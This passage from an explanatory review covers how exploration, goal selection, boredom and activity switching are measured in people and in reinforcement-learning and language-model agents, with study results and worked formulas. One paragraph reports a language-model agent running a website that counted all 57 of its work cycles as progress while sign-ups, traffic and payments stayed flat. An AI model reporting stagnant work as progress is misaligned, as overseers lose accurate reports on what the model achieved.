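In Lidayan and colleagues' comparison, adults scored higher than both intrinsic agents on all five measures. They also scored higher than children on every measure except Breadth, where the study found no significant difference. The way Breadth is scored may partly explain this, because a child who tries everything within reach can score as high as an adult who got much farther but missed something easy.

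The extrinsic agent beat the intrinsic agents on most scores and roughly equalled the adults on Mean Achievement. Mean Achievement is nearly the same as the reward the extrinsic agent was trained on, so this result is better evidence of what the training algorithm can learn than of how freely the agent explores. It does show that a million steps were enough to learn the game, which makes the intrinsic rewards the most likely reason the intrinsic agents scored lower.

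Among children, Breadth and Depth had a correlation of 0.51, which Lidayan and colleagues attribute mainly to weaker players who scored low on both. Among adults, the correlation was −0.27. The researchers suggest that proficient players choose between building on what they have and looking for something different, but this remains a conjecture because the correlation among the 24 adults is not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

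In transcripts of what people said to themselves, children spoke about 16 words a minute and adults about 8. Among the ten children with enough speech to analyse, those who stated goals more often, such as needing to mine something, also reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The share of questions showed no such correlation. The sample is very small, and a child who knows what to do next may simply have more goals to state.

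### Which measures followed people's progress?

Lidayan and colleagues computed entropy, information gain and empowerment for every player from the recordings. They described a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and by any gain in food, water or energy. They ignored ordinary movement, such as walking across a field.

Adults had higher entropy and empowerment than children and all the agents. Children matched adults on information gain. People's entropy and empowerment rose with their achievement scores, while information gain had no consistent relation to them.

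The difference comes partly from the formulas. For information gain, each pair of state and action contributes $\log(1+N)$ after $N$ tries, so the first try adds 0.69 nats and the tenth about 0.10. The researchers averaged the gain over all the transitions in an episode. Suppose one player stands in front of a tree and presses seven different buttons that do nothing, while another chops the tree seven times and collects a piece of wood each time. Both have tried seven new pairs of state and action, because carrying one more piece of wood counts as a new state, and both average 0.69 nats per press. But the first player stayed in one state, with an entropy of zero, while the second passed through seven, with an entropy of 1.95 nats. Lidayan and colleagues give much the same explanation, that people can gain a lot of information by trying actions that have no effect.

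The correlation between entropy and achievements is weak evidence about what motivates people. Most achievements in this game involve collecting or making something, and each new item changes the inventory and so creates a new state. Entropy would probably rise with achievements even if people had no interest in visiting diverse states. The correlation does show that the measure can track people's progress.

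Entropy climbed quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best by seeking novel states early on and control later. But the way the two measures are calculated would produce much the same curves even if the player's goals never changed. Because entropy is logarithmic, doubling the number of states from 100 to 200 raises it only from 4.6 to 5.3 nats if the player spends equal time in each. The researchers add up empowerment over all states, so doubling the number of states doubles the total if each state offers the same control.

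They strengthen this effect by assuming that an untried action is equally likely to lead to any state. If there are 1,000 states and the player has tried one action in a given state, its known result is easy to distinguish from the uniform guess for the other actions. The channel capacity is then already about 0.99 bits, even if the action did nothing. Total empowerment therefore partly reflects the number of states in which a player has tried any action.

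*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) gives further evidence that people care about control, this time from Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. People balanced uncertainty against empowerment when choosing combinations. Most of the language models relied mainly on uncertainty and did worse than people, with OpenAI's o1 as the exception. Unlike the totals from Crafter, this finding concerns which options people chose.

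### How an agent trained for entropy ended up with little of it

APT had the lowest entropy of the three trained agents, even though its reward is meant to increase entropy. Lidayan and colleagues call the result surprising. One likely reason is that APT's reward is based on the entropy of something different from what the researchers measured.

Liu and Abbeel train APT's encoder to place two slightly altered copies of the same image close together and different images far apart. This training does not single out tools or materials. In Crafter, the agent's view covers 72 cells. Walking into an unfamiliar forest can change most of them, while making a pickaxe changes one entry in the inventory. If distances in the learned space reflect such differences, the walk earns far more reward than the pickaxe, and a new map in every episode keeps supplying unfamiliar scenery. The researchers' entropy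 measure counts the pickaxe as a new state but ignores the walk.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adults also covered more of the map than APT did. APT may have learned poorly. In their tests on simulated bodies, Liu and Abbeel gave it five million steps without reward, five times as many as it had here, and they designed its encoder for images, not for grids of labels. Applying APT's distance measure to every player's recording would help separate the two explanations. If APT came first on that measure, its training worked and the two definitions of a state give different results.

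The two intrinsic methods in the study are also fairly old, dating from 2021. An earlier version of the study had appeared by October 2023, according to *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), a notice on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The results describe these two agents and do not set a limit on what intrinsic rewards can achieve.

### Choosing one's own goals

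In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) asked players to state their goals, which researchers have to infer in Crafter. On each turn of the study's alchemy game, the player picks one of six potions to brew, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and sees whether the flask fills or stays empty. Each potion has one fixed recipe. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one can help with another.

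Players had 12 practice trials with assigned potions, then 144 in which they chose freely. They then took a surprise test on every recipe, along with two new ones they could work out from the others. The 175 people, whose data came from an earlier experiment, earned nothing extra for learning recipes. Five language models each played a text version 50 times, with the record of their earlier trials in the prompt. One of them, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments to make it behave like a person.

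Molinaro and colleagues measured how diverse each player's goals were using the entropy of the player's choices, which is at most $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ nats for six potions. They also counted how many times a player chose the same potion twice in a row and how many times the player went through all six in a fixed order.

| Player | Goal entropy (nats) | Repeated the previous goal | Full cycles through the goals | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the test of the six potions |
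|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 1.98 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 1.56 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 0.34 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 0 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 0 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 0 | 7% | 16% |

An entropy of 1.67 nats corresponds to about 5.3 evenly used goals, and 0.12 to about 1.1. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing that potion. It was right on 87% of its free trials, but its median test score was 17%, which is what a player gets for knowing one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, always favouring the first on the list, but usually failed to make it. Despite this difference in success, the two models have the same goal entropy and nearly the same repetition rate.

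Centaur switched goals more often than people did and had fairly high entropy, yet it learned very little. A player who picked potions at random would have even higher entropy, so a wide range of goals is not evidence of learning unless researchers also test what the player knows.

People also tried recipes more methodically, for example by keeping the first ingredient fixed and changing the second. They made such moves 13 times on average, while no model averaged more than four. People differed more from one another than repeated runs of the same model did. When Molinaro and colleagues mapped all players by their goal-selection measures, each model was farther from the nearest person than people were from their nearest human neighbour.

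The gap between models and people persisted across several variations of the experiment, though individual models' results changed. Asking models to reason step by step raised Qwen3's goal entropy from 0.20 to 0.73 but lowered GPT-5's from 0.12 to 0.04. Telling models to act as university students had little effect on most measures, and replacing potions and ingredients with invented words left the overall pattern unchanged. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the original version in a web browser, as the people had, and reached a goal entropy of only 0.30. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment, and Molinaro and colleagues expect that newer models may behave differently.

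### Are people a good yardstick?

Comparing agents with people doesn't require a task, but the comparison is less fair when they start with different knowledge. In the Crafter study, 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. Someone who has played it already knows that wood makes a table and that a pickaxe breaks stone, while the agents had to discover this by trial and error. Even a newcomer to such games knows that water is for drinking and that zombies are best avoided. Minecraft experience can't explain why the adults did better than the children, because the children had more of it.

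More practice does not make up for this knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues found that agents needed over 100 times as many steps to reach scores similar to people's. This is a fair measure of how much experience in the game each needs, but it doesn't isolate how well they explore, because people bring years of experience from outside the game. A fairer test of exploration would put both in a world where earlier knowledge helps little.

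*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that with 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or counterintuitive. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The games have scores, so they don't measure exploration without a reward, but the paper also compares how much players varied their behaviour. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the similarity of successive action sequences was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a worse attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

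The people in that comparison were the three with the highest peak scores in each game, out of 21 to 30 students. Selecting people for their success makes it more likely that they had varied their strategies usefully. Whether people outscore agents also depends on which students are counted. The best student in each game averaged a peak of 84.3, above Claude Opus 5.5 at 80.1, but the top five averaged 75.1, below both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 76.2. "Human level" could mean either of these student averages, or the lower score of a typical student.

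The choice of achievements matters as much as the choice of people. Hafner picked events that mark progress in gathering, crafting and survival. An agent he trained on the game's reward for 50 million steps also dug tunnels and built bridges across lakes, but none of the 22 achievements covers either activity. A child who spent 20 minutes building a bridge would get credit only for collecting and placing stone. The finding that adults explored most broadly therefore holds for the activities on Hafner's list and for the area they covered on the map.

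Whether agents should resemble people depends on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers who want to use language models in place of human participants need the models to resemble people, including in how individuals differ from one another. Someone who wants an agent to discover as much as possible has no reason to copy people's mistakes. Molinaro and colleagues tested one such mistake with a game in which players fill fishing nets and lose their catch if they switch to a different animal. People stuck with their first choice after switching had become the better option, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 showed a similar bias. An agent that switched as soon as switching became the better option would do better than people in this game, but an agent can also differ from people and do worse. Centaur switched too readily and filled about 20 nets, compared with 39 for people.

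Molinaro and colleagues accept that matching people is not always desirable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with step-by-step reasoning are an example. With reasoning, the model repeated its previous goal only 30% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and cycled through all six potions more than twice as often as people did. Its behaviour became less human on both measures, but it got all six recipes right on the test.

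## How are boredom and switching between activities measured?

In the alchemy game, GPT-5 repeated its previous goal on 93% of its free trials, while people did so on 54%. These figures measure how often the players switched goals, but not why. One possible reason for switching is boredom, which here means a falling drive to continue an activity that offers little new. When applied to a program, "boredom" describes a pattern of behaviour or the calculation that produces it, and doesn't imply any feeling. People can also report how bored they feel, so researchers can compare those reports with how much there was to learn.

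### When people get bored

In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) asked 25 students to predict numbers from 0 to 100 that a virtual machine produced. Closer predictions earned more points. In some games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, which students could learn. In others, the machine showed the number before the student answered. In the rest, every number was equally likely, so practice couldn't help. Each student played 24 games of 30 trials and regularly rated their boredom on a slider.

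Students found the games with visible numbers most boring, then the random games, then the learnable games. Their boredom rose over time in all three. Games in which predictions improved more tended to get lower boredom ratings ($R^2 = 0.26$), but Geana and colleagues measured improvement crudely, by averaging the change in error from each trial to the next. If the changes keep their signs, the errors in the middle cancel out and the average depends only on the errors in the first and last trials, which are partly luck.

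In a second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another. The session lasted about fifty minutes regardless of how often they switched, so leaving a game didn't let them go home sooner. Nobody stayed for the maximum of 100 trials in any game. Students stayed longest in the learnable games, and their length of stay did not differ significantly between the other two kinds. The published statistics fit 24 participants rather than 20, so the exact values are uncertain. Students gave up points by leaving the games with visible numbers, which offered a perfect score on every trial, so failure or low reward can't explain why they left.

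Boredom also depends on what else is available. In a third experiment, 40 students spent twenty minutes choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs, knowing what they would do afterwards. Those who expected to watch an interesting video rated the game as more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Students who were more bored also chose the less familiar option more often, though only in games that gave them six free choices rather than one. Each group had only about ten people, but the result suggests that a log of what people did, and for how long, is not enough to tell how bored they were.

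### Learning progress

Geana and colleagues took their prediction from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in the 1990s that a learner should lose interest in two situations. If its prediction error stays low, it has already learned the activity. If the error stays high, the activity is too random to learn. What matters is learning progress, the reward that served earlier as a remedy for the noisy television. In its simplest form, it is

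$$\mathrm{LP} = \bar e_{\text{earlier}} - \bar e_{\text{recent}},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error over a stretch of attempts.

Suppose our robot's error on an unfamiliar switch falls from 1 to 0.4 over twenty presses, so its learning progress is 0.6. Its error stays at 0 on a familiar switch and at 1 on the television static, so its learning progress on both is 0. A robot that follows learning progress will therefore leave both. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes the result as a preference for activities just beyond the learner's current skills. It adds that an activity can be unlearnable either because it is random or because its causes are hidden.

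The measure also works for skills. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), agents set their own goals and receive intrinsic reward for getting better at reaching them. Such an agent would leave a goal once it could reach that goal reliably, or if practice made no difference.

Counting a rise in error as negative progress can make the robot leave an activity just when there is something new to learn. If someone rewires a familiar switch, the robot's error jumps from 0 to 1, so its learning progress is −1 and it would leave. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose using only the size of the change. This keeps the robot at the rewired switch, but it also counts chance fluctuations as progress, which matters when there are few attempts to average over.

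### What people choose when they are free to learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people follow learning progress when they choose their own activities. They analysed data from 382 people who guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. There were four families of monsters, each with its own rule. After 15 practice trials with each family, participants had 250 trials in which they could choose any family. They earned one dollar regardless of how well they did.

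The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. The other 186 could do as they wished.

| Rule for the monster's preference | Share of time, free to do as they wished | Share of time, told to prepare for a test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| One feature decides, another is irrelevant | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features combine | 22.2% | 23.2% |
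| Random, so unlearnable | 23.4% | 36.9% |

Telling people to learn led them to spend more than a third of their time on the random family, the only one they could not learn. This is a reasonable choice for someone who looks only at their success rate, because they do worst on that family. Among people who were not told to learn, 52 of 186 still mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of 196 among those who were.

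To find out what drove the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each activity $i$ at trial $t$ a value

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\,PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\,LP_{i,t},$$

where $PC$ is the number of correct answers in the last 15 attempts at that activity and $LP$ is the difference in performance between the earlier and later parts of those 15. They estimated the two weights separately for each person. For over 70% of people in each group, this model predicted choices better than models with only one of the terms, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

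The researchers then compared people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress with people who mainly sought activities with a low success rate. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. The first group also spent less time on the random family. However, the researchers did not assign people to these strategies, and someone who learns quickly also has more progress to follow.

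Fifteen attempts give only a rough measure of progress. If a person guesses at random, their success rates on the first seven and last eight attempts will typically differ by about 26 percentage points. The model can still detect a tendency across 250 choices, but a single progress value is weak evidence of why a person left an activity at a particular moment.

Leaving one activity and choosing the next are separate decisions, and a total count of switches combines them. *Boredom and curiosity*, a review, compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for something specific. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay with an activity while they were making more progress. What they chose next depended on how much progress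 they expected and on how new the alternative looked. *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) also separated the two decisions, using a hiding game in which 102 children could switch to another character whenever they liked.

### Boredom as a reward

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, build boredom out of two predictive models. A forward model $P$ predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and the action $a$. A second model $Q$, which they call the meta-model, has to predict the next state without knowing the action. The gap between them is

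$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s' \mid a,s)\,\|\,Q(s' \mid s)\big].$$

Training $Q$ on the agent's experience reduces this gap, because outcomes that used to stand out become expected. Yu and colleagues call this devaluation and identify it with boredom. The agent's intrinsic reward is devaluation progress, the amount by which the latest update reduced the gap:

$$R = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}.$$

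For example, suppose the robot at the workshop bench already knows what each of the ten switches does, but presses only two of them, equally often. If $Q$ starts by giving each gadget a probability of 1/10, the gap is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. Once $Q$ has learned that only the lamp and the fan ever come on, the gap is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. By then the robot has earned 1.61 nats in total, and it has to change its behaviour to earn more.

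If the reward were the gap, the robot would keep collecting 0.69 nats per press. When $Q$ is accurate, the average gap is the realised empowerment discussed earlier, which stays high after an agent has learned everything. Rewarding the change in the gap instead removes the incentive to stay.

Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulated square containing a spot that attracted the agent and others that repelled it. The agents gathered 30,000 steps of experience with no external reward, and the researchers then measured how accurate each agent's forward model was on an evenly sampled set of states and actions. They ran each version 128 times.

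| Agent | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for devaluation progress | 1.72% |
| Rewarded for improvement in its forward model | 1.76% |
| Given rewards recorded from the first agent at the same time step | 1.76% |
| Given random rewards | 2.06% |
| Random walk | 22.3% |

The boredom agent's lead over the other curious agents is statistically significant but small. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen run of the boredom agent beat a randomly chosen run of the second agent about 60% of the time. The random walk did far worse because it got stuck at the attracting spot.

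Yu and colleagues divided the square into 2,500 cells and calculated coverage and entropy over positions. These measures did not separate the top three agents, and Yu and colleagues describe the curious agents as "equally explorative". One of these agents received rewards from another agent's run, which were unrelated to what it had just done. High coverage is therefore not evidence that boredom drove an agent's behaviour, even in an experiment designed to build boredom in.

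### A robot with a probability of being bored

Another approach calculates boredom directly from how settled the agent's choices are. Hangl, Dunjko and colleagues (2017), in *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity*, built a two-armed robot that learns skills such as picking up a book. The robot can grasp the book only in one orientation, so it first feels which way the book is facing and then chooses a preparatory behaviour, such as rotating it by 90 degrees. In state $e$, its probability of being bored is

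$$p(\text{bored} \mid e) = 1 - \beta \hat H_e, \qquad \hat H_e = -\frac{1}{\log_2 J}\sum_{b} p(b \mid e)\log_2 p(b \mid e),$$

where $J$ is the number of preparatory behaviours, $p(b \mid e)$ is the probability of choosing behaviour $b$, and $\beta$ sets how resistant the robot is to boredom. Hangl and colleagues used $\beta = 0.8$.

With five behaviours to choose from, an untrained robot picks each one with probability 0.2. The normalised entropy $\hat H_e$ is then 1, and the probability of boredom is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Each behaviour starts with a weight of 200, and a success adds 1,000 to the weight of the behaviour that led to it. After one success, that behaviour has a probability of $1200/2000 = 0.6$ and the other four have 0.1 each. This gives

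$$\hat H_e = \frac{1.771}{2.322} \approx 0.763, \qquad p(\text{bored} \mid e) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.763 \approx 0.39.$$

If the same behaviour keeps succeeding, the probability of boredom reaches 0.53 after the second success and 0.82 after the tenth.

A bored robot uses what it has learned about its behaviours to put the book into an orientation it has not yet mastered. Hangl and colleagues switch boredom off for the next attempt, because the robot could otherwise move from one boring state to another indefinitely. In simulations based on the real robot, boredom reduced the attempts needed to reach a 90% success rate from 57 to 52. The robot received an external reward for each successful grasp, so the experiment shows that boredom can reduce the practice needed to learn a task, but it does not measure how widely the robot would explore without a reward.

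The formula has a weakness that learning progress was meant to avoid. Hangl and colleagues point out that entropy is high both when the robot has learned nothing yet and when every behaviour works equally well or equally badly. If the book were glued to the table, the robot would never come to prefer one behaviour, and its probability of boredom would stay near 0.2 however long it tried. Students in the number-guessing experiment, by contrast, left the random games early.

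### What triggers a switch

Agents can also switch between exploring and collecting reward without any measure of boredom. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, distinguish blind switching, which follows a counter or a fixed probability, from informed switching, which depends on the agent's current information. Their main informed trigger compares the reward an agent expected $k$ steps ago with what it received and still expects:

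$$D = \big|\,V_{\text{then}} - (G + \gamma^k\, V_{\text{now}})\,\big|,$$

where $V_{\text{then}}$ and $V_{\text{now}}$ are the agent's estimates of future reward $k$ steps ago and now, and $G$ is the total reward it received in between. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, also weights the rewards in $G$. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that expected 10 points, received 4 and now expects 3 more has a discrepancy of 3. A large discrepancy suggests that the agent doesn't understand its situation well, so it starts exploring.

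One study describes each agent by the share of steps it spends exploring and the median length of its exploratory periods. In one comparison, two agents each explored for 10% of their steps, in periods of ten steps. The blind agent spaced these periods evenly, while the informed agent bunched them together and left long gaps. The informed agent scored better in the two games shown, Frostbite and Gravitar, with three runs per game, but it did not do better in all seven games in the study.

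The trigger depends on an external reward, so without one every term in the formula is zero, unless we substitute an intrinsic reward. The switching rate is also a poor measure of how uncertain these agents were, because Pîslar and colleagues continually adjust the threshold for $D$ so that the agent switches at a chosen average rate. A more confusing game would change when the agent explores but not, on average, how often.

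### Measuring switching from an activity log

For an agent whose internal calculations are hidden, an observer can divide the run into equal periods and label each with an activity. If $x_t$ is the activity in period $t$ of $T$ periods, four measures describe the sequence:

- **Time per activity** is the share of periods with each label.
- **Switching rate** is the number of times $x_{t+1}$ differs from $x_t$, divided by $T-1$.
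- **Return rate** is the share of switches that lead back to an activity the agent has done before.
- **Conditional entropy** is how unpredictable the next activity is once we know the current one:

$$H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t) = -\sum_a p(a)\sum_b p(b \mid a)\log_2 p(b \mid a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of transitions that start from activity $a$ and $p(b \mid a)$ is the share of those that lead to $b$.

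Three invented agents each spend four periods on A, four on B and four on C.

| Measure | AAAABBBBCCCC | ABCABCABCABC | ACABBCACBABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Entropy of activities | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Switches in 11 transitions | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Return rate | 0 of 2 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Conditional entropy | 0.59 bits | 0 bits | 1.16 bits |

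Coverage and entropy are identical across the logs because they don't depend on order. The agent that works in blocks switches least, but its next activity is less predictable than that of the agent that cycles. In the block agent's log, A leads to A three times and to B once, which gives 0.81 bits. B leads to B three times and to C once, which also gives 0.81 bits, and C always leads to C. Weighting these by the number of transitions from each activity gives $(4 \times 0.81 + 4 \times 0.81 + 3 \times 0)/11 \approx 0.59$ bits. The only uncertainty is when the agent will switch, since it always goes from A to B and from B to C. In the cycling agent's log, A always leads to B, B to C and C to A, so the next activity is never uncertain.

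Estimating conditional entropy accurately requires a long log. Three activities allow nine kinds of transition, and eleven observations are too few to estimate nine probabilities well. Even if an agent picked each activity at random, the estimate from a log this short would usually be lower than the true value of 1.58 bits.

Some training methods discourage repetition regardless of order. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalize the agent slightly whenever an action produces an observation it has already seen in the same episode. If each letter in our logs stood for one fixed observation, each of the three agents would be penalized nine times. More generally, they prove that for episodes of equal length, the total penalty depends only on the number of different observations.

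Two copies of a small language model were trained to do household tasks in a text game, one with the penalty for repetition and one without. The penalty reduced the share of steps that repeated an earlier observation from 59.3% to 37.0%, and the share of moves to a place already visited from 68.6% to 41.3%. Both agents also had a task reward, which kept them from pursuing novelty for its own sake. The method recognises a repeat only if the text matches exactly. That works in this game, where the same situation always produces the same words, but an agent watching television static would never be penalised, because each frame is different.

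### Why more switching is not better exploration

Whether an agent should stay or switch depends on how an activity's yield changes over time. Suppose each letter in our logs stands for an hour and starting a different activity takes 20 minutes of preparation. The agent that works in blocks loses 40 minutes to switching, while the cycling agent loses 220 minutes. If an activity produces results only from its third consecutive hour, the cycling agent gets nothing from it. But if something new appears in each room of the house every hour, the cycling agent will find it sooner.

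Frequent switching can also increase boredom in people who are trying to escape it. Tam and Inzlicht (2024), in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, found this in seven experiments on skipping between and within online videos, with 1,223 participants. The British Psychological Society summarises their explanation as disturbed attention and reduced immersion. An agent could fall into a similar pattern without feeling anything if it left each activity before there was anything to gain and so recorded every activity as unproductive.

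New activity can also hide a lack of progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a language-model agent that ran a consumer website for about six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 evaluated cycles of its own work as progress, although sign-ups, traffic and payments stayed at zero or flat. A cycle counted as a success if it produced a new way of analysing the problem.

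### How labels and time windows change the count

If the builder sorts blocks by colour, sorts them by size and then stacks them, an observer could record three activities with two switches, or one activity with no switches. The counts depend on how broad the labels are, as island agent 12's figures did. To compare two agents, an observer has to use the same list of labels for both, and should check whether the ranking stays the same with a broader or narrower list.

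Labelling errors add switches that never happened. If an agent does one thing all day and a labeller mislabels 5% of periods at random, most errors create two false switches, one into the wrong label and one back out. The measured switching rate will be about 10% instead of zero.

The length of the periods can reverse which agent appears to switch more. If we look at only every third period of our logs, ABCABCABCABC becomes AAAA, with no switches, and AAAABBBBCCCC becomes AABC, with two switches in three transitions. Shorter periods lower the switching rate. If we split each period into ten, the cycling agent still switches 11 times, but out of 119 transitions instead of 11, so its rate falls from 100% to about 9%. Switches per hour would stay the same in this case and are easier to compare, provided the periods are short enough to catch every change.

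### Telling boredom from other causes

An agent can switch activities because of boredom, an interruption, repeated failure or a schedule, and the log may look the same in each case. The causes differ in what happens before the switch and in what would change its timing.

| Cause | What comes before the switch | What should change its timing |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Learning or new observations dwindle | Adding something new to the activity delays the switch |
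| Distraction | An outside event occurs, even if the activity is still productive | Removing the event prevents the switch |
| Failure | Attempts at a goal keep failing | Making the goal easier delays the switch |
| Schedule | A fixed time or number of steps passes | Changing the timer moves the switch |

An agent that leaves an activity that is impossible to learn may be bored or may be reacting to failure, because it both fails and makes no progress. Activities with guaranteed success help separate these explanations. The students who left games with visible numbers could not fail, so boredom explains their behaviour better than frustration does. If an agent left impossible activities but repeated mastered ones forever, failure would be the better explanation.

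Distraction is harder to separate from boredom, because boredom can make an agent easier to distract. *Inattention over time-on-task*, a study of people who use other media while working, draws on the idea that the value of continuing a task falls over time while the value of the alternatives rises. On this view, a phone notification may trigger a switch that boredom had already made likely. An experimenter could interrupt the agent in the same way at random moments and check whether it responds more often when its current activity has stopped producing anything new.

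Time also complicates the measurement, because people in Geana and colleagues' first experiment grew more bored as they played, even in learnable games. *Task performance errors and rewards affect voluntary task choices* reports that people switched tasks more often when the rewards for them changed. Because boredom from a long session might also have increased switching, the researchers compared these results with those of 37 people who received no rewards for their choice of task. Experiments on agents similarly need to compare two runs of equal length that differ only in how much the agent can still gain from the activity.

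Switching in language-model agents needs careful interpretation because the surrounding program may cause it. An agent that begins a different project after an hourly restart may have lost track of the old one, and one that stops early or repeats itself may be following habits from training. An agent's statements about its own state are also weak evidence. Cloos and colleagues' workspace file described the agent as easily bored, so a note in which the agent calls itself bored may only repeat the prompt. A better test would be whether the agent leaves an activity sooner when the activity stops producing anything new, and whether it still does so without the description of it as easily bored.

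## Does broader exploration make an agent better at later tasks?

Exploring without a reward often prepares an agent for a later task, but the agent that explored most broadly doesn't always do best. Researchers test this by letting agents explore with no extrinsic reward, then giving them a downstream task, such as carrying a block to the kitchen. Every agent now earns the same kind of reward, so we can compare their scores directly, unlike their intrinsic rewards.

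### What the agent carries into the task

The tests differ in what survives from the exploration phase and how much practice the agent gets.

| Test | What carries over | Practice on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | The agent's policy, or its learned model of the environment | None |
| Few-shot adaptation | The same, sometimes with its stored experience | A limited number of steps |
| Training a new agent | Only the recorded experience | None; researchers add rewards to the recording |

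Some agents described as "zero-shot" still get information about the reward. In the study by Keller and colleagues, a separate network uses the exploration data to learn which states earn reward in the task, and a task policy trains on its predictions. Neither affects how the agent explores. If our robot never happened to bring a block into the kitchen, its experience contains no example of the reward, so the reward network has little to learn from.

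To train a new agent, researchers calculate the task's reward for every recorded step and give the labeled data to an offline learning algorithm, which learns from a fixed dataset without acting. The algorithm can combine parts of different recordings. For example, one might show a robot carrying a block to the playroom door, and another a robot carrying something from that door to the kitchen. An agent trained on varied data can therefore learn a task that the explorer never completed.

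Training a new agent on an explorer's data only works if researchers can calculate the reward afterwards. Pratticò and colleagues point out that many rewards appear only when an agent reaches a goal, and that the explorer's policy then matters more than its data. An explorer's data can cover far more than its final policy does, so the same explorer could rank first when researchers train a new agent on its data and last when they reuse its policy.

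### Three tests from 2021 and 2022

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, by Laskin and colleagues, measures how well agents learn a task with little practice after exploring without reward. Its twelve tasks are split evenly between a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm called Jaco, all simulated. Agents using each of eight methods explored for up to two million steps, then practised a task for 100,000 steps, starting from the networks they had trained while exploring. The researchers divided each score by that of an agent trained on the task itself for two million steps.

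The best methods reached 40–70% of this reference. When agents observed exact positions instead of images, starting from untrained networks worked about as well as most of the exploration methods. In 9 of 18 comparisons, later performance stayed flat or fell as the exploration phase grew longer. Laskin and colleagues did not measure how diverse the agents' data were, so we can't tell whether coverage kept rising in those cases.

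In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected a million steps with each of the same eight methods and with random actions, then trained new agents offline on the data. They call this framework ExORL. On four walker tasks, agents trained on data from ProtoRL, an entropy method, scored 106% higher on average than agents trained on data from an agent that had been learning to stand. On tasks the standing agent had not trained for, a mixture with 25% exploratory data did nearly as well as exploratory data alone.

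With the Jaco arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods. Yarats and colleagues attribute this to over-exploration, because the methods moved the arm to positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. This is the study's clearest case of wider exploration making an agent's data less useful.

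Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, tested whether a way of exploring carries over to new places. Their method, C-BET, rewards rare states and rare changes to the environment:

$$r = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)},$$

where $N(s')$ counts visits to the new state and $N(c)$ counts how often the agent has caused the same change. If our robot opens a door for the second time and reaches a state it has never seen, it earns 1/3. If it crosses a familiar floor and both counts are 100, it earns 1/200. The researchers reset the counts at random moments so that the reward would not shrink to zero.

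The agents explored three gridworlds with keys, doors and boxes, then moved to ten, seven of them new. Before any training on the task, the researchers counted how many different interactions each agent had with objects and how often it reached the goal by exploring alone. C-BET did best on both measures. An agent rewarded only for visiting rare states tried many interactions in unfamiliar mazes but seldom reached the goal. In familiar gridworlds it tried fewer and reached the goal more often, so for this agent, more interactions did not coincide with more success.

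The agents then trained on the tasks. For ICM-style curiosity, RND and RIDE (a method that rewards changes in learned features), exploring beforehand hurt later learning in all but the two easiest environments. These agents learned better when they started from scratch with both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the gridworlds were so predictable that prediction errors vanished before the policies had learned to explore.

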